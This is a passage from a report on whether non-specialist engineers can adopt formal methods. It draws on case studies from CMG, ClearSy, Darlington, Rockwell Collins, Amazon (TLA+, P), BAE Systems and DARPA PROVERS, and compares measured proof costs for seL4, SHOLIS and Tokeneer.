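At first everyone at CMG wrote Z in a different style, and colleagues found the results hard to understand. The team then agreed on a standard for Z, similar to a coding standard. Among other things, it put the new value on the left of an equation, which does not change the meaning but lets a programmer turn the equation directly into an assignment. Developing the standard took a lot of time, but afterwards programmers and testers could work from the specifications much more easily.

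The University of Twente supported the team, but the university's experts knew most about syntax, semantics and proof techniques. CMG needed help using Z in a large project, and the university had little experience with that. A company that hires a logician to help its engineers could easily make the same mistake.

Writing the specifications exposed more errors than checking them later did. The team did not fully prove any of the code, but the programmers introduced relatively few defects when they translated the specifications by hand. Most team members thought formal methods had improved the system, and the team estimated that it had cost about the same as it would have without them. These are impressions, because nobody also built the system without formal methods for comparison, and the team introduced several other quality measures at the same time.

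The French company ClearSy has taught a similar progression for more than twenty years. It sells Atelier B, the main tool for the B method, which is the predecessor of Event-B and carries refinement all the way to program code. Lecomte, in *Teaching and Training in Formalisation with B*, describes three courses of four days each, for at most ten trainees and two trainers:

| Course | What trainees learn | Practice required beforehand |
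|---|---|---|
| Understand B | reading a model and its properties | none, but school mathematics at the level of a scientific baccalauréat |
| Practice B | changing a model and building a new one | at least one month, intensive |
| Prove B | working with the automatic and interactive provers | several more months, intensive |

The exercises soon become realistic. In the first course, trainees work out for themselves what must always be true of three switches that connect three batteries to a device, for example that there is never a short circuit. Later in the course, they complete a model that determines which blocks of a railway line are occupied, using detectors that are inaccurate at the edges and sometimes faulty.

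Some engineers do not keep up with the training. In a typical group, one or two people work faster than the trainers expect. Of the rest, some understand what they are doing, some follow instructions, and some copy from others or do something else. Lecomte relates this to a claim by the psychologist Jean Piaget that only a third of people can handle abstraction. The proportion is a trainer's impression rather than a measurement, but ClearSy acts on it by testing engineers when it recruits them, since it has found that most software developers lack an aptitude for formal modelling. Together with the departures at CMG, this suggests that a manager can't give the task to whoever is free.

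### A notation for nuclear engineers

*Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods in an Industrial Project* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) covers thirteen years of work on the software for the computers that monitor the reactor at the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario and shut it down when necessary. In 1989, a verification team described the existing program in mathematical tables. The regulators concluded that the software was safe but should be redesigned to make it easier to maintain. The people who most needed to read the specifications were nuclear engineers, not programmers, and when the project tried to use the same kind of table for requirements, they found it close to unreadable.

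The changes that won them over were small. Somebody new to the tables suggested turning them sideways, so that they read from left to right like ordinary text. The project also removed most of the special symbols around the names of variables and replaced them with short prefixes, such as "k" for a constant. Finally, it allowed English phrases in the tables, provided that another table defined each phrase exactly. One of these phrases concerns the limit on neutron power at which the computer shuts the reactor down. An operator can request or cancel a special limit, called "Abnormal 1", with two buttons:

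| ON button | OFF button | "Abnormal 1" limit |
|---|---|---|
| not pressed | not pressed | no change |
| not pressed | pressed | cancelled |
| pressed | not pressed | requested |
| pressed | pressed | requested |

The table is still mathematics. If C₁ to Cₙ are the conditions in its rows, two rules must hold:

```
Cᵢ ∧ Cⱼ  ⇔  FALSE     for any two different rows
C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ  ⇔  TRUE
```

The first rule requires that two rows never apply at once, and the second that one row always applies. Without the last row, the table would not specify what happens when an operator presses both buttons. A nuclear engineer reading the table would probably notice the gap. The Dutch team made this kind of mistake in Z, leaving cases out of definitions, and could find the omissions only by laborious manual checking.

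Readable tables did not prevent every misunderstanding, and timing was still the hardest problem after thirteen years. For example, the requirements stated how often the computer had to re-evaluate certain inputs, but not how this applied to some intermediate results. One group concluded that any frequency was acceptable, and another that no deviation was allowed. Both cited the precision of the mathematics to support their reading, and the resulting design differed significantly from what the verifiers expected.

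Comparing the design with the requirements by hand took too much effort, so the project team wrote software that extracted the tables from word processor documents and passed them to PVS, a proof assistant, which did part of the comparison by proof. Wassyng and Lawford attribute the success mainly to good people and a utility that was willing to pay, and they consider the methods too costly without reliable tools. Darlington therefore provides little evidence about what a small team can afford, although a team of any size could turn its tables sideways.

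### Why proof stayed difficult

Lecomte calls proof the stumbling block in teaching B. Modelling behaviour and stating properties are fairly easy to explain. Trainees find it much harder to decide whether a failed proof is due to the model or to the prover. One exercise in the third course asks for proofs of statements such as

```
ii − ii = 0
```

where ii is a natural number. The minus sign in B can also mean the difference between two sets, and this ambiguity can prevent the prover from simplifying the formula. A beginner who looks for the error in his model will not find one. The tool's age doesn't help either. ClearSy froze the core of its prover in 1998, because a change might invalidate tens of thousands of finished proofs, and each interactive proof costs about 35 euros. It has since connected newer provers from outside, which reduce the amount of manual work.

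In the mid-2000s ClearSy introduced a tool that refines B models automatically, hoping to make refinement more accessible. The tool did not have the effect the company hoped for. When its rules don't cover a case, the user has to write a new rule, which requires already knowing how to refine.

Rockwell Collins, an American maker of aircraft electronics, began with proof and only later turned to model checking. Miller, in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, reports on both. In 1993 and 1994 the company worked with specialists from SRI International, a research institute, to verify a processor called the AAMP5. Each instruction of a processor runs as a series of smaller steps, the microcode, and the proof had to show that these steps have the effect described in the programmer's manual:

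```
abs( iₙ( … i₁(m) ) )  =  I( abs(m) )
```

Here m is the detailed internal state of the processor, i₁ to iₙ are the microcode steps, and I is the instruction as a programmer knows it. The function abs reduces the detailed state to the parts a programmer can see, much as a linking invariant connects two models. Running the steps and then reducing the state must give the same result as reducing the state and then applying the instruction.

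SRI built the models, and the project completed proofs for eleven instructions. Including management and education, this took about 3,390 hours, or 308 per instruction. A second processor, the AAMP-FV, averaged about 38 hours per instruction, partly because its designers had learned enough to write the PVS specifications themselves, so no PVS expert had to learn the design first. Miller concludes that developers can master the tools more easily than verification experts can master a complex product.

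The figures are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. The first total includes more than 2,200 hours of specification, much of it for instructions that nobody proved correct. Proof alone took about 73 hours per instruction on the first processor and at most 38 on the second. The second processor was also simpler and designed to be easy to verify, and the team could reuse earlier proofs. Experience certainly reduced the work, but the improvement in proof alone was probably closer to a factor of two or three than to the factor of eight in the averages.

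### Checking a design after every change

Rockwell Collins had more success in handing over model checking to its engineers, who already designed software in Simulink, a graphical language from which a tool generates code. Together with the University of Minnesota, the company built a translator from Simulink to several model checkers, so nobody had to write a separate formal model. One of the translator's first large applications was a window manager, which decides what information appears on each cockpit display, including after a display fails. Specialists ran the checks while each translation needed manual work, but the developers were happy to take over once translation took only minutes. They wrote their own properties, examined the counterexamples and eventually repeated the check after every design change. The project checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions.

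Miller estimates that engineers can use such model checkers effectively after a couple of days of training, if someone continues to mentor them. The estimate applies to designs with true-or-false values, short lists of options and small whole numbers. One flight control system was full of floating-point numbers, which the team had to convert into scaled integers, much as the Nancy group did for its convoys. The conversion lost precision, so the check could still find errors but could not guarantee that there were none. Miller doubts that product developers would have time to learn such techniques.

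Two separate teams examined the same part of a flight control program for an unmanned aircraft, one using model checking and the other using testing. The model-checking team reported 12 errors, while the testing team found none despite spending almost 50% more time. But Miller notes that the testing was not comprehensive. Three of the 12 reported errors were features that the developers had not built yet, two were changes to requirements and one was a duplicate. None of the other six was serious enough to affect flight safety.

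Capgemini, a consulting and engineering company, found that tools can cause trouble even for people who know formal specification well. Its team had written specifications in Z since at least 1994, but their evaluation of Event-B in 2017 gave mixed results (Hammond, 2021, *Safety and Security Case Study Experiences with Event-B and Rodin*). They modelled part of Tokeneer, a system that lets people into a secure area after checking a token and a fingerprint, but lost time to incompatible plug-ins and struggled to animate the model. When they tried again in 2021 with newer tools, they could divide the model into manageable pieces, draw parts of it as diagrams, complete an animation and do more of the proofs.

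The team also modelled a modern railway signalling system. One of its invariants is a collision property. Every train has a movement authority, which is permission to run over a certain stretch of track, and no two authorities may overlap. In simplified notation:

```
t1 ≠ t2   ⇒   track(t1) ∩ track(t2) = ∅
```

To animate such a model, an engineer has to supply an example track layout that satisfies every condition in the model. Even a simple layout took several attempts. Some conditions needed for the proof were too complex for the animation tool to evaluate, so the team had to maintain an additional version of the model for proof. In Event-B, they also had to split some changes to the system into several events, so some of the invariants they wanted were true only after the last event. For example, if one event gives a stretch of track to the second train before another event takes it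 from the first, the two trains' authorities overlap until the second event occurs.

As Hammond expected, proof required a lot of labour and specialist skill. He was also unsure whether the approach would work for complete specifications. A team of beginners would face all these problems while still learning the notation.

### Which tasks the newcomers took over

Newly trained engineers read formal specifications successfully in the Dutch and Canadian projects. They also wrote them at Bosch, at CMG and for the second Rockwell processor, but this took months of practice and often an intermediate notation or a house style. Whether they could run a model checker depended more on how much work specialists had already put into the tool than on the engineers themselves. Model checking needed a mathematical background at CMG, where engineers wrote Promela models by hand, while the translator at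 Rockwell Collins let ordinary developers do it as part of their daily work.

The evidence that newcomers can do difficult proofs by themselves is much weaker. Bosch's proof statistics don't show who did the thirteen hard ones. SRI's experts took part in both processor projects. Most of ClearSy's trainees attended only the first two courses and did not take the one on proof.

Lecomte warns companies against letting their engineers write the models and hiring a specialist for the proofs. Since a failed proof may require a change to the model, he argues that modelling and proof are effective only if the same person does both. If he is right, either the specialist has to learn the product or the engineer has to learn proof, and the work on the second processor at Rockwell Collins suggests that the engineer has less to learn.

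### Who writes these reports

Almost everyone who wrote these accounts took part in the work or sold it. Wassyng and Lawford were consultants to the utility. Two of the Dutch report's three authors worked for CMG, and the company paid the third for part of his work. NASA and the US Air Force funded trials at Rockwell Collins, and British public money supported Capgemini's. In the foreword to the book on DEPLOY, Michael Jackson writes that the project "succeeded brilliantly" in its larger aim of learning lessons, and he praises the contributors for their honesty. Jackson invented the Problem Frames that Bosch used, and the editors thank him in the preface as a consultant to the project.

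This makes general verdicts such as "successful" or "profitable" the least reliable part of the reports. The complaints are more reliable. Bosch had no obvious reason to exaggerate Rodin's crashes while it was working with Rodin's developers, and Capgemini gained little by listing everything that went wrong in a case study it considered successful. ClearSy's statement that most developers lack the ability for formal modelling is harder to judge, because it may discourage customers from buying a course but may also encourage them to hire ClearSy's own engineers.

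Selection bias is a more serious problem, because nobody has to write about a project that failed. DEPLOY is a partial exception because its companies had promised the European Union an assessment covering both good and bad experiences, so a report would have appeared even if Event-B had been useless to them. The other accounts were voluntary. A small company that sent two engineers on a course and gave up after a month of failed proofs would probably have had no research partner who wanted to write a paper about it.

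Some successes go unreported for a similar reason. Miller points out that companies have less need than researchers to publicise their use of formal methods, and that many firms with safety- or security-critical products routinely use their own formal tools without publishing much about them. But most of these companies already have specialists, so we would probably learn less about beginners from their unreported work than from that of companies that gave up.

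## Reports from teams that chose lighter tools than full proof

At Rockwell Collins, product engineers took over model checking, but specialists still did the proofs. Two other companies decided to do without proof, at least at first. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, began model-checking the designs of its services in 2011. A team at the defence company BAE Systems wanted tools that scan existing code without any specification. Neither approach requires engineers to find invariants or guide proofs, the two hardest skills. But model-checking a design doesn't catch errors that programmers introduce when they implement it. A scanner finds only general kinds of error, such as reading past the end of an array, and can't detect violations of a system's own requirements, such as keeping two robots off the same section of track.

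### A specification and a run of the checker at Amazon

Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) describe the first years of this work in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. Amazon chose TLA+, a language for describing systems with simple set theory and logic. Engineers at every level learned it from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their free time and without help. Several preferred PlusCal, which looks more like a programming language and is automatically translated into TLA+.

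An engineer first writes down what must go right, for example that the system never loses committed data. Then come the design and its surroundings, including lost messages, disk errors, crashes and the actions of human operators. For the one-robot track section, the core of a specification could look like this, where n' is the value of n after a step:

```
Init    ==  n = 0  ∧  occ = FALSE
Enter   ==  occ = FALSE  ∧  n' = n + 1  ∧  occ' = TRUE
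Leave   ==  n > 0  ∧  n' = n − 1  ∧  occ' = occ
Sense   ==  n' = n  ∧  occ' = (n > 0)
Next    ==  Enter ∨ Leave ∨ Sense
Safe    ==  n ≤ 1
```

This controller sets the flag itself when it admits a robot, without waiting for the slow sensor, which corrects the flag later. The model checker, TLC, starts in the state that Init describes, finds every state reachable from there through Next, and checks Safe in each one. Here it finds three states and no violation.

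But in the model, a robot is inside the section as soon as the controller admits it. If the engineer splits Enter into two steps, permission and entry, the checker finds a collision. The controller gives the first robot permission and sets the flag. Before that robot enters, the sensor reports that the section is empty, which clears the flag. The controller then gives the second robot permission, and both drive in. That run has five steps, but a tester would see it only if the sensor happened to report between permission and entry.

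Bogdan Munteanu, one of the Amazon engineers, had a similar experience with a real algorithm, which had a bug that took months of testing to find. He spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. His team had already reviewed a fix, but when he added it to the specification, TLC found a different sequence of steps that led to the same problem. A stronger fix passed the check.

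The best-known case is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of its data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed its replication, had tested it extensively with simulated failures and had written informal proofs, which found several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and specified the design in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found a way to lose data that the reviews, tests and informal proofs had missed. The shortest run that led to the data loss had 35 steps.

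Newcombe and colleagues list the results for six components:

| Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage), network algorithm | 804 | two bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, redistribution of data | 645 | one bug, and another in the first fix |
| DynamoDB, replication and group membership | 939 | three bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks), volume management | 102 | three bugs |
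| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | none, and the check missed a liveness bug |
| Lock manager, replication | 318 | one bug, and an optimisation confirmed as safe |

That makes ten bugs in the original designs, for specifications of at most 939 lines. The check missed the liveness bug in the lock manager because nobody had set TLC to check liveness. Similarly, nobody in Nancy had used Rodin to check for deadlock.

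### What the check leaves open

Like other model checkers, TLC gives a result only for the sizes it has searched. For one part of DynamoDB, the team had to judge what size of instance was large enough to give "high confidence" that the algorithm was correct. Searching only limited sizes seems to have done little harm at Amazon, since small instances exposed bugs that much larger tests had missed.

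The larger gap is between design and code. Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how they can know the program implements the verified design, and Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we do not know." They knew of no tool that could check this for systems of Amazon's size. They think the specification still helps programmers understand the design better and turn its invariants into assertions, which the program checks as it runs.

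TLA+ also did not help with failures that involve no logical error. For example, a server pauses briefly, its clients time out and resend their requests, and the extra load slows the server further. This does not count as a failure in the model because every request still gets an answer eventually, although real customers have left by then.

### The engineers who struggled with TLA+

The figure of two to three weeks comes from people who succeeded with TLA+. Five of the six people who wrote the article used it on their own projects, and the sixth, Chris Newcombe, had introduced it. They don't report how many colleagues tried it and gave up.

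In *TLA+ at AWS*, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) reported that a search of Amazon's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, but they called its use "sporadic". Typically, an engineer with a hard problem hears about TLA+, learns it in less than a week, writes a model, repairs the design and moves on. Engineers don't necessarily update the model afterwards, so the code stops matching it. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche also asked whether these quick successes might reflect "survival bias".

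Ten years after the first article, Brooker and Desai (2025) report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that when Amazon extended formal methods beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it. They attribute this to its resemblance to mathematics, which they also admire. Their account is credible because it is an awkward admission for two people who promote such methods. It is also compatible with the earlier report, because engineers who pick up a tool at the weekend to solve their own problem are not representative of engineers across a large company.

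Amazon responded with a different language, P, which it has developed since 2019. In P, an engineer describes a system as several state machines that send each other messages, which is how Amazon's programmers already think of their services. The track controller would be one machine with the states "free" and "occupied", each robot would be another, and a request to enter would be a message. A checker explores the orders in which messages can arrive. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a customer who has just stored a file always reads the newest version, and the team found several design errors early. Brooker and Desai don't report how long P takes to learn, so the only evidence of its advantage over TLA+ for beginners is their impression and the number of teams that use it.

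A checker's output is also useful only to someone who can understand it. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), from Bosch, identifies the difficulty of understanding model checkers' results as one reason such tools are hard to introduce. Amazon's engineers could apparently follow a 35-step run, but they had designed the algorithm themselves.

### Getting closer to the code

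Amazon has since tried to narrow the gap between design and code without proving whole programs. PObserve, a tool from 2023, reads the logs of a running system and checks whether the P specification allows what happened. If a log showed two robots entering the track section with none leaving in between, PObserve would report it. PObserve finds violations only after they happen, which is harmless in a test but may be too late on a real track.

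Property-based testing needs even less mathematics. The programmer states a property, such as "after any series of requests the section holds at most one robot", and the tool tests it on many random series. When one fails, the tool shortens it until a person can see the cause. Amazon's S3 team used this throughout the development of ShardStore, part of its storage software, and combined it with simulated hardware failures. Deterministic simulation runs the whole distributed system on a simulator that controls the timing of every message, so engineers can repeat a rare failure exactly or try a message order that caused trouble before. For the overloaded server with its impatient clients, they simulate the model many times and study the statistics.

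None of these methods covers every case, but all of them can use the same specification. Brooker and Desai argue that this spreads the work of writing it over several uses. An engineer may find it hard to justify the time to write a P model for one design review, but easier if the same model is later used to check the tests and the production logs.

Amazon also applies model checking directly to C code. Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow*, describe four years of this work on boot loaders, encryption code and other low-level software. For each function, somebody writes a proof harness, a small program that calls the function with every input it should be able to handle. For a function that reads a message, the harness could be:

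```
len  :=  any whole number
assume   len ≤ 8
msg  :=  any array of len bytes
parse(msg, len)
```

The checker translates the harness and the function into one formula and uses a solver to check whether any message makes "parse" read outside the array. The result applies to the actual code and covers every message of up to eight bytes. It extends to longer messages only if someone shows that they add no new cases. A harness looks much like a unit test, except that "any" replaces the example values, so a C programmer has little notation to learn. Chong and colleagues report that Amazon's developers increasingly wrote the specifications themselves. However, verification specialists had worked out the method and were there to help, so these developers had about as much support as the engineers at Rockwell Collins.

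Amazon still uses proof for a few critical parts of its systems, including its authorisation engine and some encryption routines. Brooker and Desai think the considerable investment is worthwhile for these parts.

### Electronic warfare software at BAE Systems

Amazon's engineers were designing new protocols, but the team in Li, Lam and colleagues (2026), *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, had a large existing C++ program and wanted to know which tools could find its faults. The team's engineers were proficient developers with no training in formal methods, and they already ran unit tests and a commercial scanner on every change.

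The engineers said at the start that they had little interest in tools with a new specification or annotation language, so Li and colleagues excluded proof assistants from their survey. Model checkers for designs were also of little use because few parts of the system had a model. Writing these models would have taken too much work, and the group found no tool that could derive them from C++. Rockwell Collins had avoided this problem only because its engineers already designed in Simulink.

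The group still tried two annotation-based verifiers to see how much work they would need. One test was a loop that adds up the numbers from 0 to 9:

```
j = 0;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) { j += i; }
return j;
```

They wanted to prove that the result is greater than 0. Anyone can see that it is 45, but the verifier, Frama-Clang, required seven lines of annotation for a function of five lines. Such a verifier doesn't run the loop. After the loop it knows only what the invariants state, and an invariant such as j ≥ 0 is too weak, because it would allow a result of 0. An engineer could instead supply

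```
0 ≤ i ≤ 10   and   j = i · (i − 1) / 2
```

which gives 45 when the loop stops at i = 10. Other lines name the variables that the loop changes and a quantity, the loop variant, that gets smaller in every round and so shows that the loop ends. Li and colleagues describe the loop variant merely as something that changes during the loop. The slip supports their own complaint that the vocabulary is hard for newcomers. A bounded model checker of the kind Amazon uses for C would follow the ten rounds one by one without any annotation, but for a loop of unknown length the engineer would have to set a limit.

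The second verifier, CN, needed fewer annotations for loops but required that no multiplication overflow, or exceed the largest number the machine can store. To meet this requirement, the function in Li and colleagues' example distinguishes four combinations of signs before multiplying two integers, and returns 0 if the product doesn't fit. The code passes, but a caller who multiplies 100,000 by 100,000 on an ordinary machine gets 0 without warning. A hurried engineer can therefore satisfy a verifier by making the code return a wrong result just as easily as by weakening an invariant in a model.

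A more basic obstacle was that the team had no documented requirements for individual functions. The official requirements covered the whole system, and anything the team had agreed about single functions was in its issue tracker. Someone had to work out what each function requires and guarantees before writing its contract, and simpler notation would not have solved this problem. The engineers thought in test cases, but a contract has to cover all cases at once. It must also name the memory that the function may change, which their requirements never mentioned.

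### Scanners that disagreed

The remaining choice was static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it or requiring annotations. To compare such tools, Li and colleagues used a short file with known bugs. The code decodes base64, a way of writing binary data as text in which four characters stand for three bytes. It subtracts 43 from each character's code and looks up the result in a table of 80 entries.

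If the input is just the letter A, the program still tries to decode four characters. The second is the zero that marks the end of the text, so the program looks up entry −43 and reads memory before the start of the table. Longer inputs can make it write past the end of the output. The code also copies the program's name into a 20-byte space without checking the name's length, and it never frees its memory.

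| Tool | Warnings | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck | 0 | nothing |
| Infer | 0 | nothing |
| ESBMC | 1 | the text to be copied might be missing |
| Clang's analyser | 3 | the unsafe copy and two blocks of memory never released |
| IKOS | 17 | reads and writes outside arrays, among others, but not the unreleased memory |

According to the group's overview, all five tools detect writes outside an array, but only IKOS reported the ones in the decoder. This shows that a clean report from a single scanner is weak evidence, even for common errors, though one small file can't establish which tool is best. Li and colleagues also had trouble finding out from the documentation which errors each tool covers, and their text and table are inconsistent. In the text, they list IKOS as one of three tools that detect deadlocks and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of parallel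 tasks), but in the table, IKOS detects neither and Infer detects both.

IKOS did best on the test file, but on the real code it produced the vast majority of the scanners' more than 160,000 warnings. It estimates which values each variable could have and warns whenever it can't rule out an error. About 40,000 of all the warnings concerned library code that the team had not written. Checking the rest at one minute each would take an engineer 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Some warnings were false, and Li and colleagues don't report how many were real errors, so their figures don't measure the benefit of checking them.

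The engineers nevertheless preferred scanners to annotations, and said they would adopt a new tool only if it clearly saved time and money. Li and colleagues present this as feedback from one team, not as a user study. They don't say how many engineers they asked, or report that any of them spent two weeks with a verifier, as Munteanu did with TLA+. So the report is good evidence of what a busy team will agree to try, but provides little evidence of what the team could learn.

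### What PROVERS has measured so far

BAE Systems did this work for PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), a 42-month programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA (2023) claimed in its announcement that formal methods had reached "a tipping point" and could soon be affordable for developers without training in them. According to DARPA's programme description, *PROVERS*, non-experts should be able to use the tools with as little disruption to their normal work as possible. DARPA's *PROVERS FAQ* (2023) describes the expected users as having a bachelor's or master's degree and no training in formal methods, which almost exactly matches the definition of non-specialist engineers at the beginning of this report.

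DARPA planned for a separate research centre to develop usability measures and evaluate the tools quantitatively, while another group attacked the finished systems. Collins Aerospace, the successor of Rockwell Collins, leads one of the teams. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications* (Cofer, 2024) assigns "user feedback and measurement" to Collins itself. It also describes how engineers are to write system models with contracts, generate the code framework from them and verify the components in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

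Specialists proved that seL4, a small operating system kernel, is correct. The proof originally applied to particular hardware, and adapting it to a new processor board required experts. Gerwin Klein of the company Proofcraft told the seL4 Summit (2025) that the share of supported Arm platforms with a valid proof had risen from 13% to 90% within a year, and that one new platform needed no work from proof engineers. Proofcraft proves the kernel correct once for any hardware that meets certain conditions. A tool then extracts a new platform's settings and checks them against those conditions. Teams that build on seL4 can therefore use the proof without understanding it. These figures reflect how much expert work the programme saves, but they don't show whether ordinary engineers can prove anything about their own code.

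The other published figures don't show how many untrained engineers completed a verification task, how long they took or what they got wrong either. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (2026), Tahat, Hardin and colleagues measure the computing effort of an AI assistant on one example at Collins, and Li and colleagues report the opinions of one team. In the summary of a talk scheduled for July 2026, published in CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), Cofer wrote that barriers to adoption remained in defence and aerospace companies. Three years after DARPA's announcement, these industries had not yet reached the tipping point it forecast.

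### Ceiling or first step

Some practitioners conclude that most engineers will get no further than lighter methods. Galois, an American company that develops verification tools, writes in *a foundation for high-assurance solutions* that engineers can benefit from adding a few contracts to their code, but that full proof is "simply not tenable to apply across an entire system". Its reasons are that proof doesn't always scale, the tools are hard to use, engineers are often not mathematicians, and some systems are too complex for today's technology. Galois earns money with proof, so it has little reason to understate what proof can do, although it may have a reason to present it as work for experts.

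BAE's experience supports this view, and to some extent so does Amazon's. TLA+ supports proof as well as model checking, so Amazon's engineers could have gone on to prove their designs correct after checking them with TLC, but Newcombe and colleagues describe only model checking. A proof that covers any number of servers is hard to justify to a manager if the checker has found the bugs and the service has to launch.

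Galois also offers the opposite view in its PROVERS project, described in *VERSE*, where developers write specifications next to their C code in CN, the language that BAE tried. At first they only test the code against these specifications, and later they can prove that it meets them, automatically where possible. DornerWorks, a partner of Collins, recommends a similar order. In *Rust-based Drivers & Verified Rust Applications on seL4*, VanVossen (2025) starts with a memory-safe language, adds thorough tests and then verifies the code, arguing that each step makes the next one easier.

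Whether this works depends on what a light tool leaves behind. To make the base64 decoder safe, somebody has to establish conditions such as these:

```
the length of the input is a multiple of 4
the output has room for at least 3/4 of that length
```

A property-based test or a proof harness would need both conditions, and a verifier could use them unchanged as the function's contract, so an engineer who has written them for a test has already done part of the work of a proof. IKOS's 17 warnings show where something may go wrong, but the engineer still has to work out the conditions, and may silence the warnings instead. A TLA+ specification contributes more to a proof than the warnings do, but less than the test's conditions. Its invariants record why the design works, but they are about servers and messages, and a proof of the code would also need contracts for hundreds of functions that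 don't appear in the model.

The argument that lighter tools are a first step towards proof is plausible for tools that make engineers write specifications, but weak for scanners. There is hardly any evidence that ordinary teams have gone on to proof. Amazon did move from model checking to proof, but it also hired specialists to do it. In 2023, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche showed a slide listing ten Amazon scientists of principal rank or above, including Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean. Few companies could assemble such a group, and neither article about Amazon describes an engineer who began with TLA+ at the weekend and went on to prove code.

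## Measured costs of specification and proof

Specialists did the work in nearly all the projects that measured the effort of formal proof, so the reported figures are probably too low for a team of beginners. The figures also vary widely. Applied to the same program, they could give estimates from six weeks to almost three years. Most of this variation comes from differences in what each project proved and which hours it counted.

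### Three totals for seL4

The best-known figures are for seL4, a small operating system kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C. It is 200,000 lines long, almost 27 lines for every line of C it covers. People wrote it by hand, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks it.

Sources give three different totals for the effort behind seL4. Trustworthy Systems estimates about 25 person-years for design, documentation, programming and proof combined. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives 20 person-years for the proof of functional correctness, which shows that the C code always behaves as specified if the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the unverified code hold. The blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification*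 (2025), which defends seL4 against careless comparisons, notes that the 20 person-years include libraries other projects can reuse, for example on the arithmetic of fixed-size machine words. Without them, 11 person-years remain for the kernel itself. That is the fairer figure for experts starting a similar project today, although beginners would first have to learn the libraries.

Further properties took much less effort to prove once the main proof existed. Klein and colleagues spent 40.7 person-months proving confidentiality, which means roughly that one part of the system can't learn another part's secrets. This was about five times the effort for two other security properties, so those two must have taken around eight person-months. The team proved all three for the abstract specification and carried the results over to the code by refinement. They estimate that proving confidentiality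 directly on the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years.

### Two systems in SPARK

SHOLIS is a British system that warns a ship's crew when conditions exceed the limits for a helicopter to take off or land. Its developers at Praxis Critical Systems specified it in Z and programmed it in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada with annotations for proof. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports a total effort of 19 person-years. The software has 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements and 20,000 lines of proof annotations.

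For each phase, the team recorded the effort spent and the number of faults found. The percentages in the first two columns come from King's earlier report on the project, *The Value of Verification*. The third column is the ratio of the first two.

| Phase | Faults found | Effort | Faults per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
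| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

These percentages count every error that required a change, including clerical errors. King and colleagues later used a narrower definition of a fault, and proof of the specification still found the most faults for the effort spent, by a wide margin. The proof took under six person-months, while unit testing took almost five person-years.

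The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a phase that comes early finds the easy faults first. But another comparison avoids this problem. While two engineers were proving the Z specification, an independent team was deriving test cases from the same document with similar effort. The proof work revealed 50 faults in the specification, and the work on the test cases revealed four. The engineers noticed some of the 50 without a failed proof, because they had to understand exactly what each formula meant before they could prove anything about it.

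SPARK generated about 9,000 proof obligations for the code, and the automatic prover proved 6,800 of them, or 76 percent. About 5,900 concerned run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. The tool generates these without extra annotation and proved 84 percent of them automatically, so King and colleagues consider this kind of proof much more accessible than the rest. If the 84 percent is right, the totals imply that the tool automatically proved only about 59 percent of the other 3,100 obligations, which concerned what the program should do.

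Four engineers did all the proofs. They were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had worked with formal methods for years, but only one had used the SPARK provers before. In hindsight, King and colleagues thought the code proofs required an understanding of programs and loop invariants, but no previous experience with the tool. They judged that proof in Z was commercially worthwhile only with significant experience of the notation.

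The same company, by then called Praxis High Integrity Systems, later built part of Tokeneer, the access control system that Hammond's team at Capgemini modelled again in Event-B. The US National Security Agency commissioned it to measure the productivity of this way of working. Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, break down the 260 person-days:

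| Phase | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Project management | 28.6 |
| Requirements | 26.0 |
| Specification in Z | 31.2 |
| Design of the core | 39.0 |
| Code and proof of the core | 75.4 |
| System test | 10.4 |
| Support software and integration | 41.6 |
| Acceptance | 7.8 |

The core has 9,939 lines of Ada, an average of 38 lines per day over the whole project and 203 per day during coding alone. At the coding rate, the programmers would have needed 49 days to write the core, leaving about 26 of the 75 days for proof, if both figures count coding in the same way. Writing the specification therefore seems to have taken longer than proving the code.

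The overall rate is too low because it divides the lines of the core by all 260 days, including more than 40 spent on other software. But it is also too high, because another company did much of the testing and its hours are missing from the total. Barnes and colleagues say that system testing normally takes 25 percent of their projects, but it took 4 percent of this one. They reported no defects after delivery, but AdaCore's *Tokeneer*, a later page from a company that sells SPARK tools, lists four.

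### Four years for an engine of 2,751 lines

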